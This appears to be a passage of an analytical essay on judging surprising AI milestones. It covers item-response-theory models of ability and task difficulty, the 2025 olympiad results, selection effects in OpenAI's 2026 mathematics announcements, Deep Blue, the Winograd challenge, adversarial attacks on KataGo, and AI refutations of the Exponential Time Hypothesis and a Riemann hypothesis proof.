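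| Human time | Before reasoning models | After | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 |

The prediction reproduces most of the shift, including the fastest gains, which were on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes. Gains are concentrated there for the same reason that steady progress in Go looked sudden. Raising ability by 1 unit increases a system's success rate from 2% to 5% if it starts 4 units below a task's difficulty, but from 27% to 50% if it starts 1 unit below. On easy tasks, success rates level off near 100%. A sudden increase in successes on tasks that systems used to almost always fail is therefore not by itself a reason to raise the estimated growth rate.

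The tasks over four hours are an exception, where the gain was 21 points a year rather than the predicted 12.9. But newer models nearly always ran with newer agent software, which lets a model use tools and work in steps, so METR's data can't separate their effects. Meng and colleagues then used LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems that models answer directly, without such software. They estimated the ability of 66 models from the easy and medium problems alone and used those estimates to predict the models' results on the hard ones.

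Models released since September 2024 did better on the hard problems than predicted, by about 0.40 in log-odds, which is enough to raise a success rate of 18% to about 25%. This estimate assumes that hard problems have the same slope as the others. With the slope that Meng and colleagues consider most realistic, the gain would be 0.74, and it would disappear only if the slope for hard problems were about a fifth steeper than for the rest. Leaving out OpenAI's models reduces the estimate from 0.45 to 0.15, both before a small correction. The data cover only eleven developers, too few to establish that a new developer's models would show the gain.

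So a forecaster who had predicted results on hard problems from results on easier ones would have been somewhat too pessimistic, at least in competitive programming. Rising ability accounted for most of what looked like a change in the nature of progress.

### The circularity objection

Human times are expensive to collect. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, therefore estimated difficulty from AI results and converted it into human time. They used a version of item response theory with slopes, fitted to individual tasks from several tests. On the METR tasks, for which they had human times, each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time, and difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of time. Applying this relation to other tests, they estimated that the time horizon of the best models doubles about every six months.

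Meng and colleagues object that this kind of estimate is circular when the aim is to study how ability relates to difficulty. A task is rated easy because AI systems solved it, so saying that a system solved it because it was easy only repeats the result. The same problem affects any attempt to explain a milestone with a difficulty estimate based partly on that milestone.

Liu and colleagues have some evidence that their difficulty estimates reflect more than AI successes. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they predicted human times from AI results alone and compared them with the fastest recorded human solutions. About 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two. They left out every challenge that no model solved, because difficulty estimates for those are unreliable. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it means the comparison doesn't test the estimates on the tasks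 from which the next milestones will come. The agreement with METR on doubling times is weaker support, because Liu and colleagues used METR's own tasks to convert difficulty into time.

They also deleted half of the AI results at random and found that the difficulty ranking of the tasks hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.97. So a single system's results are unlikely to determine the estimated difficulty of a task that many systems have tried. Random deletion is a weak check, however. If the strongest systems' results were missing, the hardest tasks would have only failures, and their estimated difficulties would again be almost unlimited.

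Meng and colleagues avoid this circularity by using labels that people assigned without looking at AI results, such as contest difficulty and human completion time. However, these labels measure difficulty for people. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, completion time did not distinguish the tasks that are harder for AI from the easier ones, and contest organisers' difficulty ratings may likewise be wrong for AI. Nguyen and Fithian combine human labels with AI results by estimating how human time relates to AI difficulty on some families of tasks, then checking the predictions on families they had set aside. In that check, the prediction for a task does not use AI results on that task.

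Jo and Wilson would add that plain averages have the same problem, because treating any score as a measure of capability assumes a theory of what capability is. Averaging treats every question as equally informative, which is usually less plausible than the assumptions of item response theory.

A forecaster can avoid most of the circularity by estimating the system's ability from other tasks, and the task's difficulty from other systems' attempts or human evidence, so that the milestone affects neither estimate. This is feasible for a test that dozens of models have taken. But an open mathematical problem may have only one success and no record of earlier attempts by AI, and a difficulty fitted to that single result can't help explain it.

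## Which problems were solved, out of how many, and could older systems solve them

When AI solves an open mathematical problem, a forecaster needs evidence beyond the solution to judge how hard the problem was. This evidence includes how difficult experts rated the problem, whether an older system can also solve it, and how many other problems the developer tried without success. It has changed how people interpret several well-known results since 2025.

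### How hard the olympiad problems were

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved the same five of the six proof problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals were weak evidence of progress, because the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved.

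The difficulty ratings come from Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. On his MOHS scale, a higher number means he judges an olympiad problem to be harder for contestants. Most years have two easy problems, two medium ones and two hard ones. In 2025, five of the six were rated 25 or less, which had happened in only one other year since 2000. The sixth was rated 50, a level that only two other olympiad problems had reached in that time.

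| Problem | MOHS rating | AI result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 olympiad, problem 1 | 5 | Both new models solved it |
| 2025 olympiad, problems 4 and 5 | 15 | Both new models solved them |
| 2025 olympiad, problem 2 | 20 | Both new models solved it |
| 2025 olympiad, problem 3 | 25 | Both new models solved it |
| 2025 US olympiad, problem 2 | 30 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think solved it by May 2025 |
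| 2024 olympiad, problem 6 | 40 | Google's AlphaProof solved it in 2024 |
| 2025 olympiad, problem 6 | 50 | Neither new model solved it |

Before the exam, a language model had solved a problem rated 30. AlphaProof, a specialised system that writes computer-checkable proofs in the language Lean, had solved one rated 40, although it took several days on the 2024 problems. The 2025 exam had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it could not show whether the new models could solve harder problems than either earlier system had. Anyone who knew about the earlier results had good reason to expect AI to solve the problems rated 25 or below, but only someone who expected a very large improvement would have predicted success on the sixth problem.

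Chen's ratings describe difficulty for people, though, not for AI. AlphaProof solved the problem rated 40 but failed one rated 35. Among the models publicly available in July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the olympiad problem rated 25, but none solved problem 1, which was rated 5 and concerns lines that cover a triangle of points. A contestant can see that removing a line along one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen's solution covers this step in a sentence, but the experimental models needed paragraphs of algebra. Solving problem 1 may therefore have been more of an advance than its rating suggests. Epoch AI's author, who read the proofs, guessed that the experimental models had simply needed more thinking time to work around their poor spatial intuition.

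He did credit the new models with greater reliability. Each made one submission, and its five proofs had no logical gaps. Gemini 2.5 Pro had four tries at each problem, and each time it wrote 32 answers and picked the best. If a model solves each of five problems with probability $p$, it solves all five with probability $p^5$, which is 3% when $p$ is 0.5 and 59% when $p$ is 0.9. Solving all five is therefore good evidence that a model nearly always solves problems of this kind, while one success on a problem rated 30 shows only that a model sometimes does.

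Before the exam, the same author had also written for Epoch AI about what each outcome would show. This matters because it is easy to call problems easy after AI has solved them. He warned that medals were a poor measure, because the score needed for gold depends only on how the human contestants do. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold but thought this might show nothing new, since it could grind through problems that needed no creativity. He thought gold for a language model would show that such models were getting better at writing proofs, but would not clearly show anything more. The most interesting result, in his view, would be a creative solution. He gave a 60% chance that some language model would solve three problems, but only a 5% chance that one would produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hardest.

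Both models solved problem 3, an event given a 5% probability, yet the author concluded that he had learned little. His evidence for this did not depend on the two medal-winning models. Chen had rated problem 3 at only 25, and the public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved it too. The forecast had used the problem's position in the exam to judge its difficulty, which was misleading in 2025. The models also solved five problems when he had thought three likely, and by his own earlier standard this was real progress in writing proofs.

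### Whether an older model can do it too

In May 2026, a dispute arose over a similar comparison with a public model. OpenAI had announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed 80 years ago. The conjecture concerns how to place a given number of points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that a certain arrangement was essentially the best, but the model found a better one. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of this one.

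In The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objected that the announcement had no controls. He argued that to show the new model was more capable, OpenAI needed to show that earlier models could not solve the same problem. Without that evidence, the company might have succeeded because it searched through many of Erdős's problems, because this one was unusually easy, or because it had found a better way to prompt the model.

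Xiao Ma, a mathematician known for work on one of Hilbert's problems, then got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already public, to produce the same disproof. The only hints Hoel found in the transcript were that Ma told the model a disproof was known, asked it for a few profound ideas and then asked it to expand on one. Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's work on reasoning, replied that the new model mattered because it made such discoveries easier. Hoel compared Ma's hint to the feather in *Dumbo*, which the elephant believes he needs in order to fly. On the most sceptical view, he wrote, all that anyone knew for sure was that the new model could produce the disproof without the hint.

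The hint may have helped a good deal. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro could infer from it that the problem was worth attempting and had been solved by a disproof. A developer can give a model encouragement on any problem without knowing the answer, and Hoel thought this would be simple to automate. But knowing to look for a disproof was real information. Some people have suggested that Erdős's authority led mathematicians to try to prove the conjecture instead, and a model trained on their papers might have done the same. Ma also knew which problem to choose. A developer with a list of 500 conjectures, each of which could be true or false, has 1,000 possible questions to try, while Ma could start with the one that OpenAI's model had already answered.

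Published reproductions are also a selected sample, because people who give a newly solved problem to an old model and get nothing useful seldom publish the transcript. Hoel acknowledged that he did not know everything about Ma's result.

Brown's claim can be true even if Ma's result is sound. Suppose that, without a hint, the older model would disprove the conjecture in one run out of a hundred and the newer model in one out of ten. Both models can do the task, but the newer one is 2.4 units more capable on the log-odds scale of item response theory. A single success by the older model shows that it can do the task, but not how much better the newer model is.

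An older model's success can still show that AI is more capable than people had thought. Before May 2026, few people would have expected ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to disprove an 80-year-old conjecture, even with a hint. If it could, they had been underestimating a model they could already use. Its success would therefore mainly change estimates of when AI gained the capability, making a sudden jump in the newest model less likely and an earlier, unnoticed gain more likely.

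Hoel saw the same pattern in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was too dangerous to release because it was so good at finding security flaws. Existing models could reproduce its best-known example if someone searched thoroughly enough. Hoel thought Mythos was probably also a real advance, but that nobody could separate the advance from the effect of the money and talent Anthropic had devoted to a neglected problem.

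He also asked why many more mathematical problems were not being solved if existing models were so close. Many more were solved within three months. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented results from an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model. One result showed that non-sofic groups exist. A group is an algebraic structure that describes symmetries, and it is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. The question of whether every group is sofic had been open for 27 years, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*.

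*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the AI commentator thezvi, reports that two models already on the market, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, soon proved the existence of non-sofic groups in their ordinary chat interfaces. He concluded that there had been an overhang of proofs that existing models could find once somebody asked. This resembles Hippke's hardware overhang in chess, except that here the software existed too and only had to be asked. Even so, thezvi believed that Astra was a substantial advance, and that OpenAI had tried these problems because it had noticed the improvement.

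The August reproductions may have needed no hint about the method, but someone had chosen the problem because Astra had just solved it. An older model that solves a problem before anyone announces a solution is better evidence of what older systems can do. After OpenAI published hundreds more results in October, a social media user called Sauers said that agents running on Sol, Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had already solved some of the same problems. In a post that thezvi quotes, Sauers asked what percentage of the results required OpenAI's internal model. Nobody has answered that by running older models on the whole list. A fair comparison would give the old and new models the same problems, prompts and computing power, with no information about which problems had solutions, and count how many each solved.

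### How many problems OpenAI tried

OpenAI described its August results as "a selection of ten". Brown confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success, although it had not spent much on each. OpenAI estimated that the text its model generated to find the ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at Sol's prices, a figure that excludes the failures. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without solving them, so any number of attempts quoted for August is rumour. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) cites a 45% success rate for an announcement before October, but its only source for that rate is a post on X.

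OpenAI did report how many problems it attempted for its release of 6 October 2026. It posed roughly 4,000 to an internal model and published results on 372 of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

Reports of this release give several totals. OpenAI first posted 722 manuscripts. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error in a proof, which left 719, and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The company sorts the manuscripts into 372 families. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI.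 Vědci protestují*, a Czech report that draws on The New York Times, gives 377 results without explaining the difference. The number of families is the best figure to compare with the 4,000 attempts, because many manuscripts deal with the same problem.

The model solved roughly 9.3% of the problems (372 of 4,000). Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. Counting only full solutions lowers the total to about 234 and the share to 5.9%. The model may also have solved other problems, since International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* states that the company published the results it judged significant enough.

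If OpenAI had obtained the same 372 results by trying only 400 problems, the headline would hardly change, but the model would have solved 93% of what it tried. The table compares the two cases, assuming that the problems' difficulties follow a bell curve and that the model solves every problem up to its ability. The table's values are in standard deviations from the average difficulty of the problems tried.

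| | 372 solved out of 4,000 | 372 solved out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Share solved | 9.3% | 93% |
| The model's ability | 1.32 below average | 1.48 above average |
| Average difficulty of the solved problems | 1.79 below average | 0.14 below average |

If the model attempted 400 problems, a forecaster could expect it to solve nearly any similar open problem. If it attempted 4,000, the typical problem is still too hard for it, and it has about a one in eleven chance of solving one picked at random.

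The model solves the easiest problems and fails on the rest, so the 372 it solved are easier on average than the full 4,000. This is hard to see from outside because all 4,000 may have had similar reputations beforehand. Someone who reads only about the 372 and assumes they are as hard as their reputation will conclude that AI has reached the level of the average open problem, when in this example it is 1.32 standard deviations below that level. A problem can be easier than its reputation because the necessary ideas are already published but nobody has combined them. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's August results came from combining ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019.

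Solving 9.3% of a pool of long-standing open problems is still remarkable, and the share could rise quickly. If the model's ability grew by one standard deviation, it would solve 37% of the same pool.

The share would mean something different if luck, not difficulty, decided which problems the model solved. At one extreme, the model has a 9.3% chance of solving each problem. At the other, it always solves the same 9.3% and never solves the rest. Running it again on the 372 problems it solved would distinguish these cases, because it would solve only about 35 of them in the first and all of them in the second. Nguyen and Fithian's finding that repeated attempts at METR's tasks usually end the same way suggests that the truth is nearer the second, but nobody outside OpenAI can check. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland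 similarly said people should treat the claim that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

Counting failed attempts also raises the thinking time per published result. If they took as long as successful ones, OpenAI used about 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking in total, or 32 hours for each published result instead of three.

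According to thezvi, the prompt for most of these problems told the model to resolve the problem even if it was open. This is relevant to the dispute about Ma's hint, because OpenAI was giving its own model some of the encouragement that Ma had given ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. However, OpenAI gave it for all the problems, including those the model failed to solve.

OpenAI has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* points out. A list of failures would show whether the model did badly in particular fields, and whether experts could have predicted which problems it would solve. As a partial substitute, Leech and colleagues note that the results include 90 of the top 500 open problems on a ranking that AI systems produced. If OpenAI tried all 500, it published solutions to 18% of them and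 about 8% of the other 3,500 problems. Fame would then be a poor guide to which problems are hard for the model, unless OpenAI was more inclined to publish results on famous problems.

An earlier exercise called First Proof avoided this uncertainty by fixing ten problems in advance. According to The Sociable, its organisers found that models such as GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink wrote confident proofs of all ten, but expert reviewers upheld only two. The failures were visible as well as the successes, but ten problems are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Two out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

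### A target named in advance

Selection is a problem when people learn which tasks matter only after AI has done them. An Anthropic mathematician and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In comments that thezvi reproduces, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this case was different because for three decades people had named this one result in advance as the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He allowed that one could reasonably ask of earlier results whether AI was solving the famous problems that turned out to be easier for it.

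A short calculation supports his reasoning. If a weak AI has a 1% chance of solving any given famous problem and a strong AI has a 30% chance, both will almost certainly solve at least one of 1,000 such problems. If people would be impressed by any of those solutions, a success is almost no evidence about which AI they have. If they named one problem beforehand, the strong AI would be 30 times as likely to solve it.

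The Riemann hypothesis may not have been the only such target. Yudkowsky named it publicly in December 2024, when he asked readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved it. But he had also named other warning signs, such as strong play at Go and a sudden jump in machines' ability to write programs. The hypothesis was also one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, and six of them were still open at the start of 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI had its model attempt the prize problems as a group after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. The model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

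Allowing for six targets weakens the evidence only moderately. The weak AI has about a 6% chance of solving at least one of the six, and the strong AI has about an 88% chance, so success is still about 15 times as likely for the strong AI. By the end of November, AI had solved or helped solve at least two of the six, which makes selection an even poorer explanation.

Naming a target in advance may encourage a laboratory to spend unusually large amounts on it. OpenAI used millions of dollars' worth of computing power on the prize problems, while its average October result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A success on a famous target is therefore better evidence of what a laboratory can achieve with a very large effort than of what its model can do routinely.

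Naming a target in advance also doesn't show that people judged its difficulty correctly. Hofstadter named chess as a sign of general intelligence seventeen years before Deep Blue first beat Kasparov in a game. Chess wasn't chosen after the fact, but the win was still poor evidence of general intelligence. The Riemann hypothesis may be similar. Mathematicians failed to prove it for more than 150 years, which shows that it was hard for people but not which abilities a machine needed. Yudkowsky also claimed that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. Whether he is right depends on how Claude and the mathematician found the proof, not on how long ago people chose the target.

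## What the solution itself shows about the task

After an AI solves a problem, people can examine its method. If the method also works on many other tasks, the success is better evidence of general capability than if it works on only one. If the solution soon turns out to be short, the task was probably easier than its reputation. The more guidance people gave, the less the AI contributed. If several groups find the solution independently, luck is a poor explanation for the success.

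### Deep Blue's methods

Many people thought Deep Blue's victory showed little about AI because the machine relied on specialised chips and on examining 200 million positions a second. But they disagreed about what was wrong with this method.

In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the computer scientist Drew McDermott admits that he had been badly wrong about chess. After Kasparov won the 1996 match, McDermott told his introductory AI class that computers would need many years to challenge the best players. He still thought that Deep Blue was unintelligent because it was so narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece or discuss a game it had just won. But he rejected the argument that it was unintelligent because it searched "blindly" through millions of moves. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, so the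 workings of an intelligent machine will look just as blind. Suppose that a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the position with 10,000 that he has studied. People call it insight when the right one occurs to him, even though they would call it a trick if a computer checked the same 10,000 one by one.

McDermott wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had made nearly the same comparison a year earlier to argue that a machine could bypass thought. McDermott's criterion, breadth, is more useful to a forecaster because a later machine could meet it, whereas no machine could satisfy a demand that its computations not look mechanical.

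The two parts of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) disagree about Deep Blue's method. Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster who had expected Kasparov to win easily, credits brute calculation. Herbert Simon and Toshinori Munakata credit chess knowledge for most of the improvement since 1996. Deep Blue had become twice as fast, and it considered only four or five continuations at each turn after discarding the rest. By the formula for search depth, doubling the speed therefore deepened the search by only $\log 2/\log 4.5$, or about 0.46, of a turn. Grandmasters had noticed a change in its play, especially in how it adapted to different kinds of position. Simon and Munakata attribute this change to a large library of openings, better scoring of positions and the ability to value the same piece differently in different positions.

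The match scores fit the team's account, though twelve games are too few to rely on. Deep Blue lost by 4 to 2 in 1996 and won by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, which corresponds to a gain of nearly 180 Elo points. Its speed doubled between the matches, but that explains only 60 of those points by the team's rule of 200 points for a tenfold increase in speed.

If Simon and Munakata were right, Deep Blue was more sophisticated than Seirawan thought but no more general, because it only had knowledge about chess. They concluded that programmers could not keep entering such knowledge by hand and that machines would have to learn patterns themselves, as AlphaGo later did. Stockfish 8 later matched Kasparov's level while doing a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's search. The first solution to a task can therefore make the task look more dependent on brute force than it is.

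### The AI effect

Soon after a machine has done a task, critics have often decided that the task does not require intelligence. Pamela McCorduck described this habit, now called the AI effect, in *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI. AI researchers usually bring it up to complain that critics keep changing the standard for intelligence.

Sometimes the critics have learned something about the task, as when Deep Blue showed that a machine could beat the world chess champion without broad intelligence. But the same evidence should make them less confident that the next task they name requires broad intelligence. If they choose that task by the same reasoning and dismiss it in the same way after a machine succeeds, they will never update their beliefs about AI progress.

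Probability theory offers a way to tell the difference. A forecaster's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome. Suppose that, before learning whether a program will succeed at some task, a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI has broad reasoning ability.

| Outcome | Probability | Belief in broad ability afterwards |
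|---|---|---|
| Success by a general method | 10% | 90% |
| Success by a narrow method | 20% | 15% |
| No success | 70% | 11% |

The weighted average is 20%, so these beliefs are consistent. After a narrow success, the forecaster may lower their estimate of broad ability from 20% to 15% because a general success would have raised it to 90%. A critic who would drop to 15% after *any* success averages only about 12.5%. That critic's estimate falls whatever happens, which is a sign of bias.

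People can guard against this bias by saying before the event which methods would count, as Brundage did for Go when he named learning from self-play alone and superhuman play at other games. The criteria should be things an observer can check, such as whether the same system copes with changed rules or unrelated tasks, because people can disagree indefinitely about whether a machine "really understands". Developers also often can't explain how a neural network reaches its answers, so its behaviour may be the only evidence available.

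### Success without the expected ability

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a test of common sense. It consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and the same sentence ending in "too small". The machine has to say what "it" refers to. People know at once that "it" is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Levesque thought that a machine would also need some knowledge of the world to answer, because the wording contains so few clues.

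In a 2016 contest based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, the best program answered about 58% of the questions correctly, not much better than guessing. By 2019, systems built on language models were scoring above 90%. Ernest Davis, who had helped develop the test, reviewed its history with Vid Kocijan and other colleagues in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). They accepted that machines had beaten the test, but not that machines had acquired common sense.

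The best systems had trained on tens of thousands of similar questions. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested popular language models without such training, and gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right. The models did no better than chance. Scoring by pairs is stricter because a model that always chooses the trophy gets half the sentences right but none of the pairs.

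Language models have since become good at such questions without special training. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, a larger and harder collection, after seeing only five examples. People score about 94%. The 2019 results overstated the models' common sense at the time, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that machines were far from answering such questions.

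Strong Go programs also turned out to lack an ability that people had taken for granted. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a free Go program that learns from self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. Their program gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surrounds it. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late to save the group. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet human amateurs can beat the attacking program. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned this strategy and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

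No set of Elo ratings can reproduce these results. The attacking program's 97% score against KataGo implies that it is about 600 points stronger. KataGo is far stronger than the amateurs, but the amateurs beat the attacking program. A single rating cannot describe the attacking program's ability because it had specialised in exploiting one weakness in KataGo.

KataGo's developers then added positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others, including a different type of neural network. Newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trick. AlphaGo still reached the milestone that people had named when it beat Lee Sedol. But anyone who concluded from that win that neural networks had learned the same concepts as human players, and would be as reliable in strange positions, should no longer believe it.

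### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Deep Blue was both the solver of the chess problem and the solution. When a language model finds a proof, the solver and the solution are separate. A model that can do many other things may still find a short, specialised proof, so such a proof does not show that the model can do little else.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It is about a logic problem called 3-SAT, which gives $n$ true-or-false variables and a list of conditions. Each condition involves three variables and requires at least one of them to have the value stated for it. The task is to decide whether any assignment of values satisfies every condition. There are $2^n$ assignments to try. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about $2^{cn}$ steps, for some fixed $c$ above zero.

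In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, which is essentially

$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The factor multiplying $n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, which the hypothesis ruled out, but it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring a constant, it is 1 for 65,536 variables and still 0.5 for $2^{256}$ variables. The algorithm also gives nothing new for many other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

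Part of the surprise was mathematical: the hypothesis is false. No AI could have refuted it if it had been true. Suppose a forecaster thought it had a 20% chance of being false, and that AI had a 5% chance of refuting it by the end of 2026 if it was false. The forecaster's probability of a refutation by AI was then 1 in 100. Learning that the hypothesis is false accounts for a factor of 5, and the remaining factor of 20 has to be explained by AI's ability and the problem's difficulty. In AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Paturi recalls being surprised, while Ryan Williams of MIT, a well-known sceptic of the hypothesis, felt vindicated. Because Williams already doubted the hypothesis, he had less surprise to explain.

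Simpler proofs soon followed. OpenAI announced its result on a Monday, and by Wednesday Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof that aimed for simplicity instead of the fastest algorithm. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary, self-contained proof of 18 pages (Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*). So the refutation doesn't need a vast new theory, and the problem was probably easier than how long it stayed open suggested.

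But a short proof can still be hard to find. If a proof has 20 steps and each step offers 10 plausible moves, there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences. Someone who can narrow each step to two moves still has about a million sequences to consider. Quick simplification is also weaker evidence than it used to be, because AI can now help with it. Mazor and Pass credit themselves with the main ideas, but they used ChatGPT extensively to explore possible constructions and to turn proof sketches into formal arguments.

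The original discovery needed very little guidance, at least at Anthropic. According to the provenance statement in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, while producing 14 million tokens, or very roughly ten million words. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. This is good evidence that the model could do the mathematics itself, although "no human input" doesn't necessarily mean the model chose the problem.

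Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, a Polish report, describes the two laboratories' proofs as nearly identical. It dates both discoveries to 16 October, a coincidence that shocked Impagliazzo. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* gives the same date for OpenAI's proof. If each model had been equally likely to succeed on any day in October, the dates would have matched one time in 31. The match may be chance, or similar models may have been working on similar lists of famous problems.

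Two models succeeded, so one model getting lucky is an unlikely explanation, but either high ability or an easy task would make both successes likely. The models also weren't fully independent, since they presumably learned from much of the same mathematical literature. If their proofs are as similar as the report suggests, that literature may have made one approach the natural one to try. Anthropic's paper cites a 2024 result by Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski that two other conjectures about computational complexity cannot both be true, so specialists already knew that at least one conjecture in this area was false.

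Human experts could read the same literature but did not find the refutation in 27 years. It is hard to know how many tried. Geekweek cites an estimate by Anthropic that more than 800 papers relied on the hypothesis, but people who assume a hypothesis are not trying to refute it. The short proofs suggest that much of the surprise comes from the task being easier than expected. But the model, without guidance, found an idea that specialists had missed, which suggests that a good part of the surprise comes from AI being more capable than expected.

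### The Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof that he and Claude had found, as 17 million lines of Lean. Two groups of Lean experts confirmed it the next day. Claude's explanation in ordinary mathematical language was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. Kevin Buzzard, who helped verify the proof, says in Hindustan Times (2026) that mathematicians know it is correct but don't know what it is.

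That makes it difficult to judge how new the ideas are. In October an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement, and the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that proof uses many ideas that people had already toyed with. At first glance, he thinks the November proof of the full hypothesis has "completely different ingredients". If he is right about both, the October result mainly showed that existing ideas could be used to prove more than mathematicians had realised, and the November result is better evidence of a new capability. His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much of the new proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much relies on existing techniques.

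Poor writing can make the ideas in an AI proof look stranger than they are, so first impressions can mislead. Another of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In messages that Aaronson quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she called the central construction "alien craziness", but thought that a proof using a more natural one might exist. She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help.

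In the letter that thezvi quotes, Alpöge calls the Riemann proof a descendant of an argument by Stepanov, which settled a version of the hypothesis for function fields, systems that resemble the whole numbers but are easier to work with. Stepanov's argument relied on a kind of repetition that is hard to reproduce with whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of theta lifts, an existing construction in number theory. The chain has about $\sqrt{X}$ links for studying the primes up to $X$, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million.

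In March, Terence Tao had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an interview quoted by Understanding AI, that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's description sounds more like a new connection. He also wrote that the argument contains far more mathematics than he had once imagined it would need, and that he expects others to simplify it massively, probably right away. As with the computing power needed for chess, the length of the shortest known proof is only an upper limit on what the problem requires, so seventeen million lines are weak evidence that the problem is very hard. If mathematicians reduce the proof to a few hundred pages of familiar techniques, more of the surprise should be attributed to the task being easier than expected.

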